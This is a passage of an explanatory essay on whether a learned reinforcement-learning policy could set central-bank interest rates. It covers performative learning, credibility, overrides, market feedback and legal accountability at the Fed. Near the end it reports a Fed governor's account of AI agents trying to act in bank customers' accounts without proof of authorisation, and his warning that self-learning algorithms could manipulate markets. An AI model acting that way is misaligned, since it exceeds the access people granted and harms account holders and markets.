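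Freezing the policy does not fully solve the problem either. Bullard and Cho (2005), in *Escapist Policy Rules*, studied a policymaker who stays committed to a Taylor-type rule. In their model, the economy can still leave its normal equilibrium and enter a long period of very low inflation and interest rates.

### Aiming for the best policy directly

Performative reinforcement learning extends these ideas from predictions to policies. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022), a policy can change both the rewards a program receives and how conditions develop from one period to the next. This is closer to monetary policy, where a loss of public trust changes how long inflation lasts.

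They give an example with two actions, A and B. The more often the program chooses A, the lower A's reward and the higher B's. With one set of numbers that fits their formula, always choosing B yields a reward of 0.5 per period, while choosing A a quarter of the time yields 0.525. But B's reward is always at least as high as A's, so retraining a program on its own data gives no reason to choose A. Firm responses to inflation are rather like A. Each one reduces output, but together they preserve the trust that makes inflation easy to control in all other periods.

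Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if the program's objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few choices. The penalty makes the policy change less from one round of retraining to the next. In their proof, it grows with the fourth power of the program's horizon. For a central bank that discounts the future by 1 percent a quarter, that multiplies the penalty by 100 million. A smaller penalty might work in practice, but one of that size would outweigh any inflation target.

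Chen and Huang (2025) point out in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that all earlier work of this kind aimed only for stable policies. Their method is the first proven to reach the optimal policy in a manageable amount of computation, although it too needs a penalty that outweighs the public's reaction. It tries two policies, one slightly to each side of the current one, lets the environment respond to each, and moves towards the one that did better.

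In the economy of the worked example, this would keep the program from staying at 6 percent inflation. If the central bank committed to 5.9 percent and people came to expect it, the loss would be 19.2, compared with 20.8 at 6.1 percent. The program would therefore keep lowering inflation until it reached 2 percent.

But the central bank would have to wait for expectations to adjust before measuring the loss. If people still expected 6 percent, inflation of 5.9 and 6.1 percent would both have a loss of 20.05, slightly worse than the 20 from leaving policy alone, so the program would keep inflation at 6 percent. The basic theory avoids this problem by assuming that the environment responds fully to each new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) drops that assumption and lets today's environment depend on yesterday's. Its method can keep the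 same policy in use for several rounds before retraining.

For a central bank, those rounds would take years. Testing each of a Taylor rule's two coefficients slightly above and slightly below its current value would require four trials. If people took three years to adjust to each trial, the bank would need twelve years to learn which way to move the coefficients, and it would then have to start again from the new policy. Testing a neural network this way would take far longer because it has far more coefficients.

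In *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, Chen, Chen and Li (2024) suggest a way to learn more from each trial. They argue that people can't work through a complicated policy and respond only to a few of its features, as college applicants might respond to the weight a college puts on test scores. A program can then learn how thousands of individuals respond to those features, instead of how a whole population responds to every parameter. A central bank could similarly survey many firms about how strongly they expect it to respond to inflation, and compare their answers with the prices they set. Firms disagree about the central bank's policy, so their expectations would vary somewhat even under a single policy. But firms that expect a weak response may also differ from others in other ways, and the bank would have to separate those effects.

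### Policies that tolerate several models

A central bank that can't find out how the public will react can look for a policy that does acceptably under many possible reactions. Economists have taken this approach to monetary policy since well before learned policies. John Taylor and John Williams reviewed the results in *Simple and Robust Rules for Monetary Policy* (2010) and concluded that a simple rule does nearly as well in a given model as the best policy for that model, and that the best policy for one model can do badly in others. Unlike a complicated policy, a rule with two or three coefficients has little room to exploit details peculiar to one model.

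Designers could apply the same principle to reinforcement learning by drawing a different simulated economy for each training history. The program would then learn the policy with the best average score across them. This would help with the Lucas critique only if the economies differed in how people react to policy. If a thousand simulators had different oil shocks but the same unresponsive public, the weak-response program would still score best in all of them.

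Such a policy gives up some performance if the most likely model is right. The table shows the loss per shock for the earlier example.

| If policy turns weak, inflation carried over each year | Weak response | Firm response |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (people never notice) | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| 30% | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| 80% | 25.0 | 10.1 |

Compared with the weak response, the firm response raises the loss per shock by about 1 if people would never notice a change, and lowers it by about 15 if they would react strongly. If those are the only two possibilities, the firm response has the lower average loss whenever the chance of a strong reaction is above about 6 percent. At a 3 percent chance, the weak response has the lower average loss, 9.6 against 10.1, so a bank that chose the firm one would be accepting an average loss about 5 percent higher in exchange for protection against a strong reaction.

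Real policies can lose more performance when they are made to work across different models of the economy. When Hinterlang and Tänzer tested their best learned rule in eleven structural models, it delivered less than half the improvement of a rule tuned separately to each model. No central bank could have achieved the larger improvement, because nobody knows which model is right, but the difference shows how much a central bank would gain from better knowledge of the economy.

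The designers also have to decide how much weight to give each model. If they train the program to do as well as possible in the worst case, a single far-fetched model can determine the policy. For example, if any rate rise causes a banking crisis in one model, the program would learn to tolerate inflation. Averaging results across the models avoids this, but the designers must largely guess the probability of each model. Neither method protects against a mistake that all the models share, such as the common assumption that people understand a new policy from its first day.

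### Experimenting with real interest rates

The remaining possibility is for the system to learn the public's reaction by experiment. Reinforcement learning systems normally explore by trying actions that look inferior in case they turn out better. This harms no one in a simulator, but a central bank that explored would be changing people's mortgage costs and jobs to gain information.

Since small departures from its usual policy go unnoticed, the bank would have to respond weakly for long enough that people came to expect it. Cho and colleagues say the government in their model is caught in an "experimentation trap". It could learn the truth only by trying a wider range of inflation rates, and its current beliefs give it no reason to try them. Its escapes begin when chance events produce the evidence that such an experiment would have provided.

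The weak-response program gives a rough idea of the loss a deliberate experiment might cause. Suppose the central bank thinks it equally likely that people would never notice a weaker policy and that they would react strongly, and it tries the policy for one inflation shock. If people react strongly, the trial raises the loss by 15 and the bank returns to its old policy. If they don't, the weaker policy lowers the loss by 1 on that shock and on every later one. On average, the trial raises the loss by 7 at first and lowers it by half a point per later shock, so the bank would need about fourteen more shocks to break even, or about seventy years if large inflation shocks arrive every five years.

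Even this assumes that people would trust the bank again as soon as it returned to a firm policy. If they waited to see it respond firmly to another shock before believing it had changed, the bank would give up output during that shock without making inflation fade any faster, and the loss would be 26 instead of 10.1.

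## Would markets believe a learned policymaker, and could they exploit it?

Economists call a central bank credible when people expect it to keep its promises. A central bank that had tried a weak policy would have to regain its credibility, and a learned policymaker would start with no record. Economists have proposed several ways to make human central bankers credible despite time inconsistency, and designers could build some of these into a program.

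### Remedies designed for people

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a "conservative" central banker, one who minds inflation more than society does. People know that such a banker has little to gain from surprise inflation, so they expect lower inflation. But a banker who cares little about output will also let production fall a long way to stop an oil shock from raising prices.

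In 1995, Carl Walsh suggested a contract instead. It cuts the banker's pay by a fixed amount for each point of inflation, just enough to cancel the temptation to surprise people with inflation. Because the amount per point is fixed, the contract lowers average inflation without affecting how the banker responds to shocks.

The table applies both ideas to the worked economy and adds shocks that arrive after people have signed their wage contracts. The shocks average zero and typically move inflation by one point. The loss uses society's weights in every row.

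| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Extra inflation after a 2-point shock | Output gap after that shock | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with society's weights | 6.0% | 1.6 | −0.8% | 20.8 |
| Banker with a fifth of society's weight on output | 2.8% | 0.9 | −2.2% | 6.1 |
| Banker who ignores output | 2.0% | 0.0 | −4.0% | 8.0 |
| Banker under Walsh's contract | 2.0% | 1.6 | −0.8% | 4.8 |

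The banker who gives output a fifth of the weight that society does is close to the best Rogoff's remedy can do here. Walsh's contract does better, but the government has to enforce it. Bennett McCallum objected, also in 1995, that the government wants extra output as much as the banker does, so it may not make the contract's deduction for inflation. The contract would then only move the problem from the central bank to the government.

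Reputation can restrain a banker without a special appointment or a contract. In Barro and Gordon's account, people trust the bank until it surprises them with inflation, and then expect the high inflation of discretionary policy for a while. In the worked economy without shocks, a surprise cuts this year's loss from 4 to 0.8. If people then distrust the bank for one year, next year's loss rises from 4 to 20. The surprise is worthwhile only to a banker who gives next year's loss less than a fifth of the weight of this year's, as one about to retire might.

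### Is code a commitment?

A designer can change the output target in a program's loss function from 2 to zero in a moment, and in the worked economy this has exactly the same effect on policy as Walsh's deduction. The designer doesn't have to find a person with unusual tastes or offer anyone a bonus. The program also has no fixed term and faces no elections. It will keep applying its reaction function even in a year when breaking the promise would help, which Kydland and Prescott's policymaker could not do.

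But the people who can retrain the program, override it or switch it off still have discretion, and the public will watch them as well as the code. Suppose that the program always delivers 2 percent inflation, and that a government can override it but faces a political penalty, measured in the same units as the loss. If people expect 2 percent, an override reduces the loss from 4 to 0.8, a gain of 3.2. If people expect an override and 6 percent inflation, keeping inflation at 2 percent causes a deep recession with a loss of 100. An override then reduces the loss to 20, a gain of 80.

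So people should not trust the program if the government's penalty for overriding it is below 3.2, but they can if the penalty is above 80. Between those figures, trust and doubt are both self-fulfilling, because the government has enough reason to override the program only when people doubt it.

Argentina had a similar experience without AI. A 1991 law fixed the peso at one US dollar and left the central bank little room for judgement. The peg lasted a decade. Then, during a long recession, people began to doubt it and withdrew their deposits. The withdrawals made the peg much harder to maintain, and the government abandoned it in January 2002. The law was about as mechanical as monetary policy gets, but lawmakers could still repeal it.

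The best reply is that no commitment is absolute, so the program should be compared with a committee, which also answers to people who can change the law. Code makes departures easier to see. A committee that sets its rate half a point too low before an election can say that it read the data differently. If the bank has published its program, an override is public and somebody has to explain it. Susanne Lohmann showed in 1992 that allowing an override that penalizes the government for using it can be better than allowing none, because the government will save it for extreme conditions, when a fixed policy does the most harm.

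That reply works well for overrides but not for retraining. A bank has to update a learned policy from time to time because the economy changes, so an update isn't a sign that the bank has broken a promise. The bank could make the policy respond slightly less to inflation and describe the change as routine maintenance. To be credible, it would have to commit to the objective and the update procedure as well as the current version.

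Kydland and Prescott suggested that new policy rules take effect only after two years, by which time many of the contracts that a surprise could exploit would have expired. A central bank could likewise announce each new version of its program two years ahead. But it would then be running a program at least two years out of date, and it would need an exception for emergencies such as March 2020, so someone would have to decide what counts as an emergency. The legal limits on overrides also matter, because they largely determine the consequences of overriding the program.

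### Publishing the policy

The case for openness starts from the fact that a central bank directly controls little. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, note that almost nobody outside the banking system borrows at the overnight rate. Mortgage and corporate rates depend on where traders expect that rate to go. They cite Ben Bernanke's comparison of the economy to a car whose speed depends on how hard people expect the driver to press the accelerator over the rest of the trip. Woodford (2005), in *Central-Bank Communication and Policy Effectiveness*, also treats managing expectations as central to policy.

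Even before it had a track record, a published program could shape the expectations that mattered so much in the weak-response illustration. People could give it a hypothetical oil shock and see what interest rates it would set, whereas they learn how firm a human nominee is only when inflation rises.

Danielsson argues nearly the opposite in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes a Central Banker*. Before a government puts a person in charge, it can ask how they would act in hypothetical situations and have them justify the answer, whereas nobody knows how an AI system reasons. Each argument is right about some situations. The program's answer to a hypothetical question predicts its behavior better than a person's answer does, because the same network will later give the same answer, but a person's reasons are a better guide to situations that nobody thought to ask about.

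People could also trade on a published policy, though much of that trading would be harmless. The FedSight AI experiment suggests that the Fed's next decision is already fairly predictable a few days ahead. Traders who correctly foresee a series of rate rises push up longer-term rates immediately, which is what the bank wants.

The measured drawback of openness is that traders react more strongly to data they know the bank watches. In October 1979 the Fed began to emphasise the growth of the money stock, which it published at 4:10 on Friday afternoons. Morris and Shin report that the variance of changes in the three-month Treasury bill rate between 3:30 and 5:00 on those afternoons rose from 0.0016 to 0.0536, so the typical move grew from about 0.04 percentage points to about 0.23. Interest rates were more volatile generally during those years, which explains some of the increase. But the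 Fed had published the same figures before 1979 without anything like this reaction.

Something similar happens with jobs data. The US government surveys both households and employers. Morris and Shin cite research by George Perry that found the two surveys about equally good at tracking the labour market. Traders react far more to the employer survey, probably because they know the Fed gives it more weight. If the central bank published its network, traders could calculate the effect of every input on the next rate, so a sampling error in a heavily weighted series could move the whole bond market.

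Keeping the policy secret would avoid some of this, but it would have serious drawbacks. People would have to infer the policy from eight decisions a year, and anyone with a leaked copy would know each decision in advance. The bank could also still surprise people, which would make its promises hard to believe.

### Networks too complex to summarise

If the central bank published a large network, traders could work out how policy would respond to events, but in practice most of the people whose expectations the bank needs to anchor could not. A hedge fund could run the network on a million possible futures. A union negotiating a three-year contract would probably rely on a newspaper's description, even though wages matter more for inflation than the hedge fund's trades do.

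One remedy is to constrain the network with a rule that people can understand. The bank could promise to always keep its rate within half a percentage point of the Taylor rule, and move any recommendation outside that band to the nearest edge. The network could still respond in complicated ways inside the band, but people wouldn't need to understand it to know that the policy rate would rise by more than inflation whenever inflation rose by more than two points and the output gap was unchanged.

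A simple rule may perform only modestly worse than a complex one. In the simulated economy where Hinterlang and Tänzer's nonlinear rules did best, replacing the best of them with a formula of three numbers would have raised the loss by about 13 percent. A formula that people understand could easily make up that difference if it anchored their expectations even slightly better.

### Steering by the market's forecast

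Market prices are tempting inputs for a learned policy because they arrive every second and need no revision. In *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices*, Bernanke (2004) calls them a potentially valuable source of timely information about the economy.

Market prices may also contain information that inflation and output figures lack. *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (Barlevy, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI boom that raises productivity growth by one percentage point a year for a decade. If the boom keeps surprising people, the right policy rate in the model is about 0.75 points lower than usual. If everyone expects the boom, the right rate is about 0.5 points higher than usual, because people start spending income they have not yet earned. Inflation and the output gap behave almost identically in the two cases. A program given only those two figures could not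 determine which rate to choose, but stock prices might help, since they should rise when people expect a boom. The model is simple, but the result held when Barlevy and colleagues added consumers who can't borrow.

But prices also depend on what traders expect the bank to do. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) studied a bank that sets policy using private inflation forecasts, from either professional forecasters or asset prices. They showed that if the bank tries to keep such a forecast exactly on target, typically no set of expectations is consistent with its policy.

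For example, traders might know that an oil shock will add 2 points to next year's inflation when the bank does not. Each extra point on the policy rate takes half a point off inflation, so a rise of 4 points would keep inflation at the bank's 2 percent target. But if traders expected that rise, they would forecast 2 percent, and the bank would see no reason to raise its rate. Traders who understood this would forecast 4 percent, but the bank would then raise its rate and their forecast would be wrong.

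A bank can avoid the contradiction by letting the forecast move a little and responding in proportion. A stronger response reduces how much the forecast moves but makes a misreading more damaging. In the table, the bank misreads the forecast by 0.3 points, perhaps because few people traded that day.

| Rate response per point of forecast above target | Forecast above target after the shock | Rate rise due to the shock | Rate change due to the misreading |
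|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 38 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 11.4 |

If a central bank almost succeeds in holding the forecast on target, it can learn almost nothing from that forecast, and its policy rate mostly follows errors. For this reason, Bernanke and Woodford warn that policies close to strict targeting are also likely to have undesirable properties.

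A learned policy could develop this problem without anyone intending it. Designers would train it on years when the bank gave the forecast little weight, so a forecast 0.4 points above target would look like a small shock. Retraining could make the problem worse. With a response of 8, a reading 0.3 points too high makes the bank raise its rate too far, and inflation ends up 0.8 points below target. A reading 0.3 points too low leaves inflation 1.6 points above target. In the new data, high readings come before low inflation, so the program might learn to cut rates when the market forecasts more inflation. It could not correct for the effect of its own rate, because the rate always moved with the reading.

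Bernanke and Woodford also found that policies based on forecasts are particularly prone to indeterminacy, meaning that several sets of expectations can each come true. An imitator trained on market odds is an extreme case. The odds just before a meeting usually match the Fed's decision, so the program would learn to do whatever traders expected, regardless of inflation.

They conclude that a central bank can use private forecasts as information but must ultimately rely on an explicit structural model. Woolsey (2011) notes that they have little objection to Lars Svensson's proposal, under which the bank uses its own model and current data to determine the rate that should bring inflation to target. For a learned policy, this means the simulator has to include traders who know the program and set prices accordingly. None of the experiments with learned interest-rate policies included such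 traders.

### The bank's reflection in prices

Traders in the oil-shock example know something the bank does not, but Morris and Shin worry that traders may stop contributing what they know. In their 2005 paper, the better a central bank has been at shaping the market's beliefs, the more it sees "merely its own reflection" when it looks to the economy for guidance.

Market forecasts can echo a central bank's mistake even if everyone is sensible. Suppose each trader has some private information about inflation, such as what suppliers are charging, and has also heard the bank's forecast. That forecast helps traders predict what the bank will do and what other traders will think, so it deserves extra weight. If traders' combined private information points to 4 percent inflation and the bank mistakenly forecasts 2 percent, the market forecast will be 3.5 percent if traders give the bank's forecast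 a quarter of the weight. If they give it four fifths, the market forecast will be 2.4 percent, and the bank may take that as confirmation that it was nearly right.

Morris and Shin conclude that well-anchored prices carry little information. They cite a study of inflation forecasts for six to ten years ahead. In Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which all had inflation targets, these forecasts no longer moved with actual inflation, while in the United States and the euro area they still did. The study doesn't show that any useful information disappeared, since forecasters may have ignored recent inflation because they rightly expected the central bank to bring it back to target. But a program that read those forecasts for early signs of trouble would have found very few.

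The problem gets worse if the bank responds to market prices. *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices* (Morris and Shin, 2018) describes a bank that uses market prices to decide what to announce about future rates, while traders use the announcements to set prices. Traders give less weight to their own information, so prices become less informative to the bank. Morris and Shin suggest the bank would communicate more effectively if it relied less on market signals. Both results come from models, and nobody has measured how much information prices lose in this way.

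Bond prices would reflect a published learned policy unusually closely, because traders could run the program and price bonds according to its output. The program would then receive its own output back as data. It would have learned how much weight to give bond prices from years when they reflected a human committee's views, and nothing in those data would lead it to reduce that weight now. The bank could check for this problem by running the program with and without its market inputs. If the inputs often changed the interest rate but didn't improve inflation forecasts, they would probably be reflecting the program's own output.

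### Traders who look for gaps

Danielsson and Uthemann give a broader reason to expect trouble when an authority uses AI in financial markets. Many well-funded people in those markets want to get round the authority's controls, and they learn from each attempt. Danielsson and Uthemann describe an arms race in which both sides compete for the same specialists, data and computing power, at prices that public bodies are not used to paying. A supervisor also has to watch an almost infinitely complex system, while a firm has to find only one profitable gap.

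They distinguish two kinds of risk. Statisticians measure exogenous risk from past prices, and AI does this very well. Endogenous risk comes from people reacting to one another, as when every bank sells the same assets because it fears the others will. Endogenous risk shows up mainly in a crisis, so ordinary data contain little sign of it, and a system trained on them may misjudge how markets behave under stress.

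Traders have fewer loopholes to exploit in interest-rate policy than in financial regulation, because a central bank sets one rate in public and doesn't police thousands of firms. But if a policy responds to market prices, traders could try to manipulate those prices. For example, a program might add half a point to the policy rate for each point of expected inflation implied by bond prices. A trader who pushes that measure up by 0.1 points on the day the program reads it raises the policy rate by 0.05 points. If the trader also holds contracts that gain $4 million for each hundredth of a point, they gain $20 million, and the manipulation is profitable if it costs less than that. Averaging prices over several weeks would make it much more expensive, and a human committee would probably ignore a strange price on a single day. This is conjecture, since no central bank sets its rate this way.

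Danielsson's column ranks central banks' tasks by how well they suit AI. Day-to-day supervision and payment systems suit it best because they have plentiful data and clear rules. Advice on ordinary interest-rate decisions, based on something like the Taylor rule, comes next, and Danielsson expects that AI may come to outperform staff economists at it. Humans have the advantage in financial crises and when inflation is rising rapidly, because such events are nearly unique and experts disagree about what to do.

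The column also argues that a committee's varied experience makes its decisions more robust than a single system's, and that no existing or foreseeable AI could reach a group decision of that kind. Simulated committees such as FedSight AI do reach group decisions, but their members all run on one model, so they are likely to share its blind spots.

If a central bank followed Danielsson's ranking, it would let a program handle ordinary decisions and bring people back when inflation surged. That division of labour is sensible, but it makes credibility harder to establish. A union trying to predict the response to a large oil shock would have to judge the people who would take over, and it could learn nothing about them from the program's published code. The handover might not go smoothly either. Danielsson and Uthemann expect a system that starts as an adviser to become, in effect, the decision-maker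 as people come to depend on it.

### When households and traders use AI too

The best evidence on how AI affects private decisions comes from a randomised trial. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. One group received information about past inflation, another talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to cut back.

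The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. They hardly changed how uncertain people were about inflation or how well they understood it. This matters for the Lucas problem because a learned policy relies on the link between expected inflation and spending, among other regularities. In most models, households that expect higher inflation spend sooner, since the real cost of borrowing has fallen. If millions of them asked an assistant first and it told them to economise, that effect could weaken or reverse. By updating its assistant, an AI company could then change how a large part of the public responds to expected inflation, even if the central bank had changed nothing. The trial shows that a single short conversation has an effect, but it does not show what happens when people consult an assistant every week.

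Language models also respond to central banks' statements. *Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models* (Zarifhonarvar, 2025) used models as simulated survey respondents and found that announcements about future inflation shifted their forecasts, by amounts that varied between models. Forecasts generally differed less among proprietary models than among open-source ones. Simulated answers are weak evidence about real households, but these results suggest that people who take their forecasts from a few popular models could end up with similar expectations.

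In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Fed Governor Michael Barr said that traders who used a small group of models trained on overlapping data could all respond to news in similar ways, so a shared flaw might disrupt whole markets (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). He added that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade on its own. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that he also warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets. In the Fed's survey for its latest report on financial stability, 87 percent of contacts named AI as a salient risk.

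Barr said that major banks had already found AI agents trying to act in customers' accounts without proof that the customers had authorised them. He warned that such agents might also notice small differences in interest rates and move deposits automatically, which could speed up bank runs. The same behaviour could change how monetary policy works in calm times. Many savers now leave money in accounts that pay little, so banks can be slow to pass on a rise in the policy rate. If agents moved the money within hours, banks would have to raise deposit rates much faster, and a program trained on data from before this change would misjudge how quickly its decisions took effect.

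The central bank's program might share its training data, or even its underlying model, with the programs that traders use. Both could then make the same mistaken forecast, and bond prices would seem to confirm the bank's view even though neither the bank nor the traders had relied on the other's forecast. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities run several systems, trained on different data and bought from different suppliers. A central bank that did this would at least see when its systems disagreed, but it would still need a way to choose between them.

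## Who answers for a rate decision made by a learned system?

Twelve unelected people vote on the Fed's policy rate. Seven are governors, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The other five come from the regional Reserve banks, whose boards of directors choose them, as the Federal Reserve's *Section 12A. Federal Open Market Committee* sets out. Their decisions affect jobs and savings, but voters can't remove them. Congress accepts this because it has put safeguards in place, all designed for human decision-makers: a mandate, published reasons, hearings, fixed terms and rules for dismissal.

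### Why unelected officials may set rates

The usual argument for central bank independence is that time inconsistency is a bigger problem for politicians than for officials with long fixed terms. That explains why a country might keep the policy rate away from politicians, but not why it should trust anyone else with it. The Federal Reserve's *What is the basic legal framework* gives three pillars that address this question: goals set by Congress, a large degree of independence in pursuing them, and transparency and accountability to Congress and the public.

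In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that a legislature should give power to an independent agency only if it can state the goal clearly enough to check whether the agency is meeting it, and only if politicians would have trouble keeping their own promises. The agency should also not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses. Tucker wants the agency to publish the principles that guide its discretion, and he prefers decisions to be made by a committee whose members each have a vote, rather than by one person.

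A learned policy is a good way to keep promises as long as nobody retrains or overrides it. It is a worse way to decide who gains and who loses, because its designers have to settle part of that choice before training starts.

### The mandate leaves the weight open

The Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives* states the whole mandate in one sentence, with no weights on the goals and no deadline for reaching them. The Fed's *Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2026) adds the 2 percent inflation target but sets no fixed goal for employment, on the grounds that maximum employment changes over time and can't be measured directly. When the goals conflict, the committee promises a "balanced approach" that considers how far each goal is from being met and how long each might take to reach, but it gives no numbers for the balance.

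Most of the time this hardly matters. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve’s Mandate* (2026) points out that in a typical recession inflation is too low and unemployment too high, and a rate cut helps with both. An oil shock can raise both inflation and unemployment, and a central bank with one interest rate then has to choose which to reduce.

Suppose such a shock adds 2 points to inflation while people still expect 2 percent, and each percent of lost output takes half a point off inflation. The policy rate starts at a neutral 4 percent, and each point above that lowers output by 1 percent. Two designers say they give the Fed's goals equal weight. One means inflation and the output gap, so w = 1. The other means inflation and unemployment, so w = 0.25, because unemployment moves about half as much as output. The last row of the table shows a bank that has to get inflation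 back to 2 percent within the year.

| Objective | Policy rate | Inflation | Output gap | Rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on inflation and output | 4.8% | 3.6% | −0.8% | 0.4 points |
| Equal weight on inflation and unemployment | 6.0% | 3.0% | −2.0% | 1.0 point |
| Inflation at 2% within the year | 8.0% | 2.0% | −4.0% | 2.0 points |

The two designers' rates differ by 1.2 points. In an American labour force of about 170 million, the higher rate puts roughly a million more people out of work but keeps inflation 0.6 points lower. Either designer could call the result a balanced approach.

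Dropping the employment goal would not by itself stop the Fed from weighing jobs against inflation. In May 2026 the House Financial Services Committee marked up H.R. 5396, a bill that would make price stability the Fed's only goal. Unless the law also set a deadline, the Fed would still decide how quickly to bring inflation back to target, and a slower return protects jobs in much the same way as a larger w. The Congressional Research Service found no clear sign that a single goal changes results. In the euro area, where price stability comes first, inflation averaged 1.7 percent from 2000 to 2020 and 4.2 percent from 2021 to 2025, compared with 2.1 and 4.5 percent in the United States.

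By Tucker's test, elected legislators should choose w, because it determines who gains and who loses. Fixing the output target at zero by law would weaken the standard objection that legislators would raise w before every election. A zero target removes the excess inflation in Barro and Gordon's model, so a higher w would slow inflation's return to 2 percent after a shock without raising average inflation. A very high w would still be dangerous, since people might stop expecting inflation to return at all.

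Congress could therefore set w for several years at a time, within limits, and leave the simulator and the estimate of the output gap to the Fed. Britain divides the work similarly, with the Treasury setting the inflation target and the Bank of England choosing the rate that should meet it. Politicians who wanted lower rates would then probably argue about the output gap instead, since it is hard to estimate.

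### Is a written weight more open than a committee?

If a central bank publishes the weight w in its program's loss function, a senator can ask for the same program trained with a different w and compare the two rates after every meeting. The senator can't make this comparison if the bank says only that it takes a "balanced approach", because that phrase doesn't specify a weight.

A published loss function would also help separate bad forecasts from unpopular preferences. The Fed didn't begin raising rates until March 2022, when inflation was around 7 percent and unemployment 3.7 percent. Orphanides blames the delay on too much emphasis on employment. The Congressional Research Service thinks the employment goal may have mattered when inflation first rose, but should not have from late 2021. It thinks the Fed's main mistake was to believe that inflation would soon pass. In June 2021, Fed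 leaders projected inflation between 1.6 and 2.5 percent for 2022, but it was 6.6 percent. Both explanations rest on reading officials' statements and forecasts. With a published program, a critic could enter the inflation that actually followed, keep w the same, and conclude that the forecast was at fault if the program then called for an earlier rise.

This is a good argument for writing the weight down, but a human committee could do that too. For years, Fed staff have shown the committee simulations of the best path for interest rates under a loss function with equal weights on inflation, unemployment and changes in the rate. The committee has treated the simulations as one input among many and never adopted the weights as its own. A proposal to delegate might at least force it to address whether to set explicit weights.

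The value of w also gives the public less information than it appears to. Hinterlang and Tänzer added an extra penalty for misses of more than two points, and Wang and colleagues added one for moving the interest rate. Both terms affect how long people stay out of work after a shock, though they look like technical details. The Fed says in its statement of goals that employment may run above estimates of its maximum without necessarily endangering price stability, but a squared output gap penalises any such excess. Imitators and general-purpose language models have no w to publish.

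### Reasons and hearings

The U.S. Code requires the Fed to record the Federal Open Market Committee's votes on open-market policy, the buying and selling of securities to steer interest rates and the money supply. The Fed must also record the reasons for the committee's action "in each instance" and send the record to Congress every year. The Federal Reserve's *Section 2B. Appearances Before and Reports to the Congress* requires the chair to testify twice a year, alternating between a House and a Senate committee, and to submit a written report each time. Either committee can also call the chair after an appearance before the other.

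If a program set the rate, the Fed chair could still testify about why the Fed adopted the program, which loss function it used and when the Fed last retrained it. It would be harder to explain why the program raised the rate by half a point in June. The chair could say that this rate had the lowest expected loss, but that would be true of every rate the program set, so it wouldn't explain the June decision.

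Rerunning the program with different inputs would give a more useful answer. The chair might report that the program would have left the rate alone if unemployment had been half a point higher, and that wage growth accounted for most of the rate increase. No human committee can describe its own behaviour so exactly. Congress would then learn what the rate depended on, but not whether it should have depended on those things. If a senator asked why wage growth deserved so much weight, the chair would have to answer by describing the training data.

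A language model could write a fluent justification for each rate decision, but this might be worse than having none, because the text may not describe the calculation that produced the rate, and readers would have trouble telling. Committee minutes have a milder version of this problem, since they combine the views of people who may have voted the same way for different reasons. But committee members can dissent in public, and a senator can ask a governor in July about an argument the governor made in February.

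### Who can lose their job?

Governors serve fourteen-year terms, and under the Federal Reserve Act the president can remove them early only "for cause". The Federal Reserve says that governors can't be removed for their policy views. One term expires every two years, so a president can't normally replace the whole board at once. The five voters from the Reserve banks answer partly to the governors, because the board can suspend or remove any Reserve bank officer or director if it communicates the cause (quoted in Wilcox, 2026).

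Dismissal removes a bad policymaker, and the threat of it makes others more careful. A central bank can remove a bad program more easily than a bad governor, but the threat of removal has no effect on software, so any deterrent has to apply to the people who chose the loss function, approved the tests and put the program into use.

Holding the governors responsible is difficult because the weak-response program did its damage only after an inflation shock, and by then those who approved it might have left. Those still in office would probably not be held responsible either, because choosing a loss function is a policy judgment. A governor who approved the program without reading the test results would be easier to accuse of neglect.

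The Supreme Court considered what "for cause" means after President Trump tried to remove Fed Governor Lisa Cook in August 2025. He cited allegations, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that on 29 June 2026 the justices held, by five votes to four, that courts can review such a removal, that a governor must first get notice and a chance to respond, and that the for-cause protection is constitutional.

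The government had argued that cause covers any concern the president has about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Cook wanted to limit it to a short list of grounds, including neglect of duty and malfeasance. The majority rejected both definitions without fully defining cause itself. It required a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The courts haven't yet decided whether the president can remove Cook, and she stays in office in the meantime.

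The White House has since set up a three-member committee of inquiry to provide the missing hearing. Cook's lawyers called it a façade for a decision already made and declined to take part, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives the hearing date as 14 December.

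In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided the same day as the Cook ruling, the court struck down similar protections for members of the Federal Trade Commission. As a general rule, presidents can now dismiss senior executive officials at will, and the Fed is the only exception so far. The majority justified the exception by comparing the Fed with the First and Second Banks of the United States, which had considerable independence in the country's early decades.

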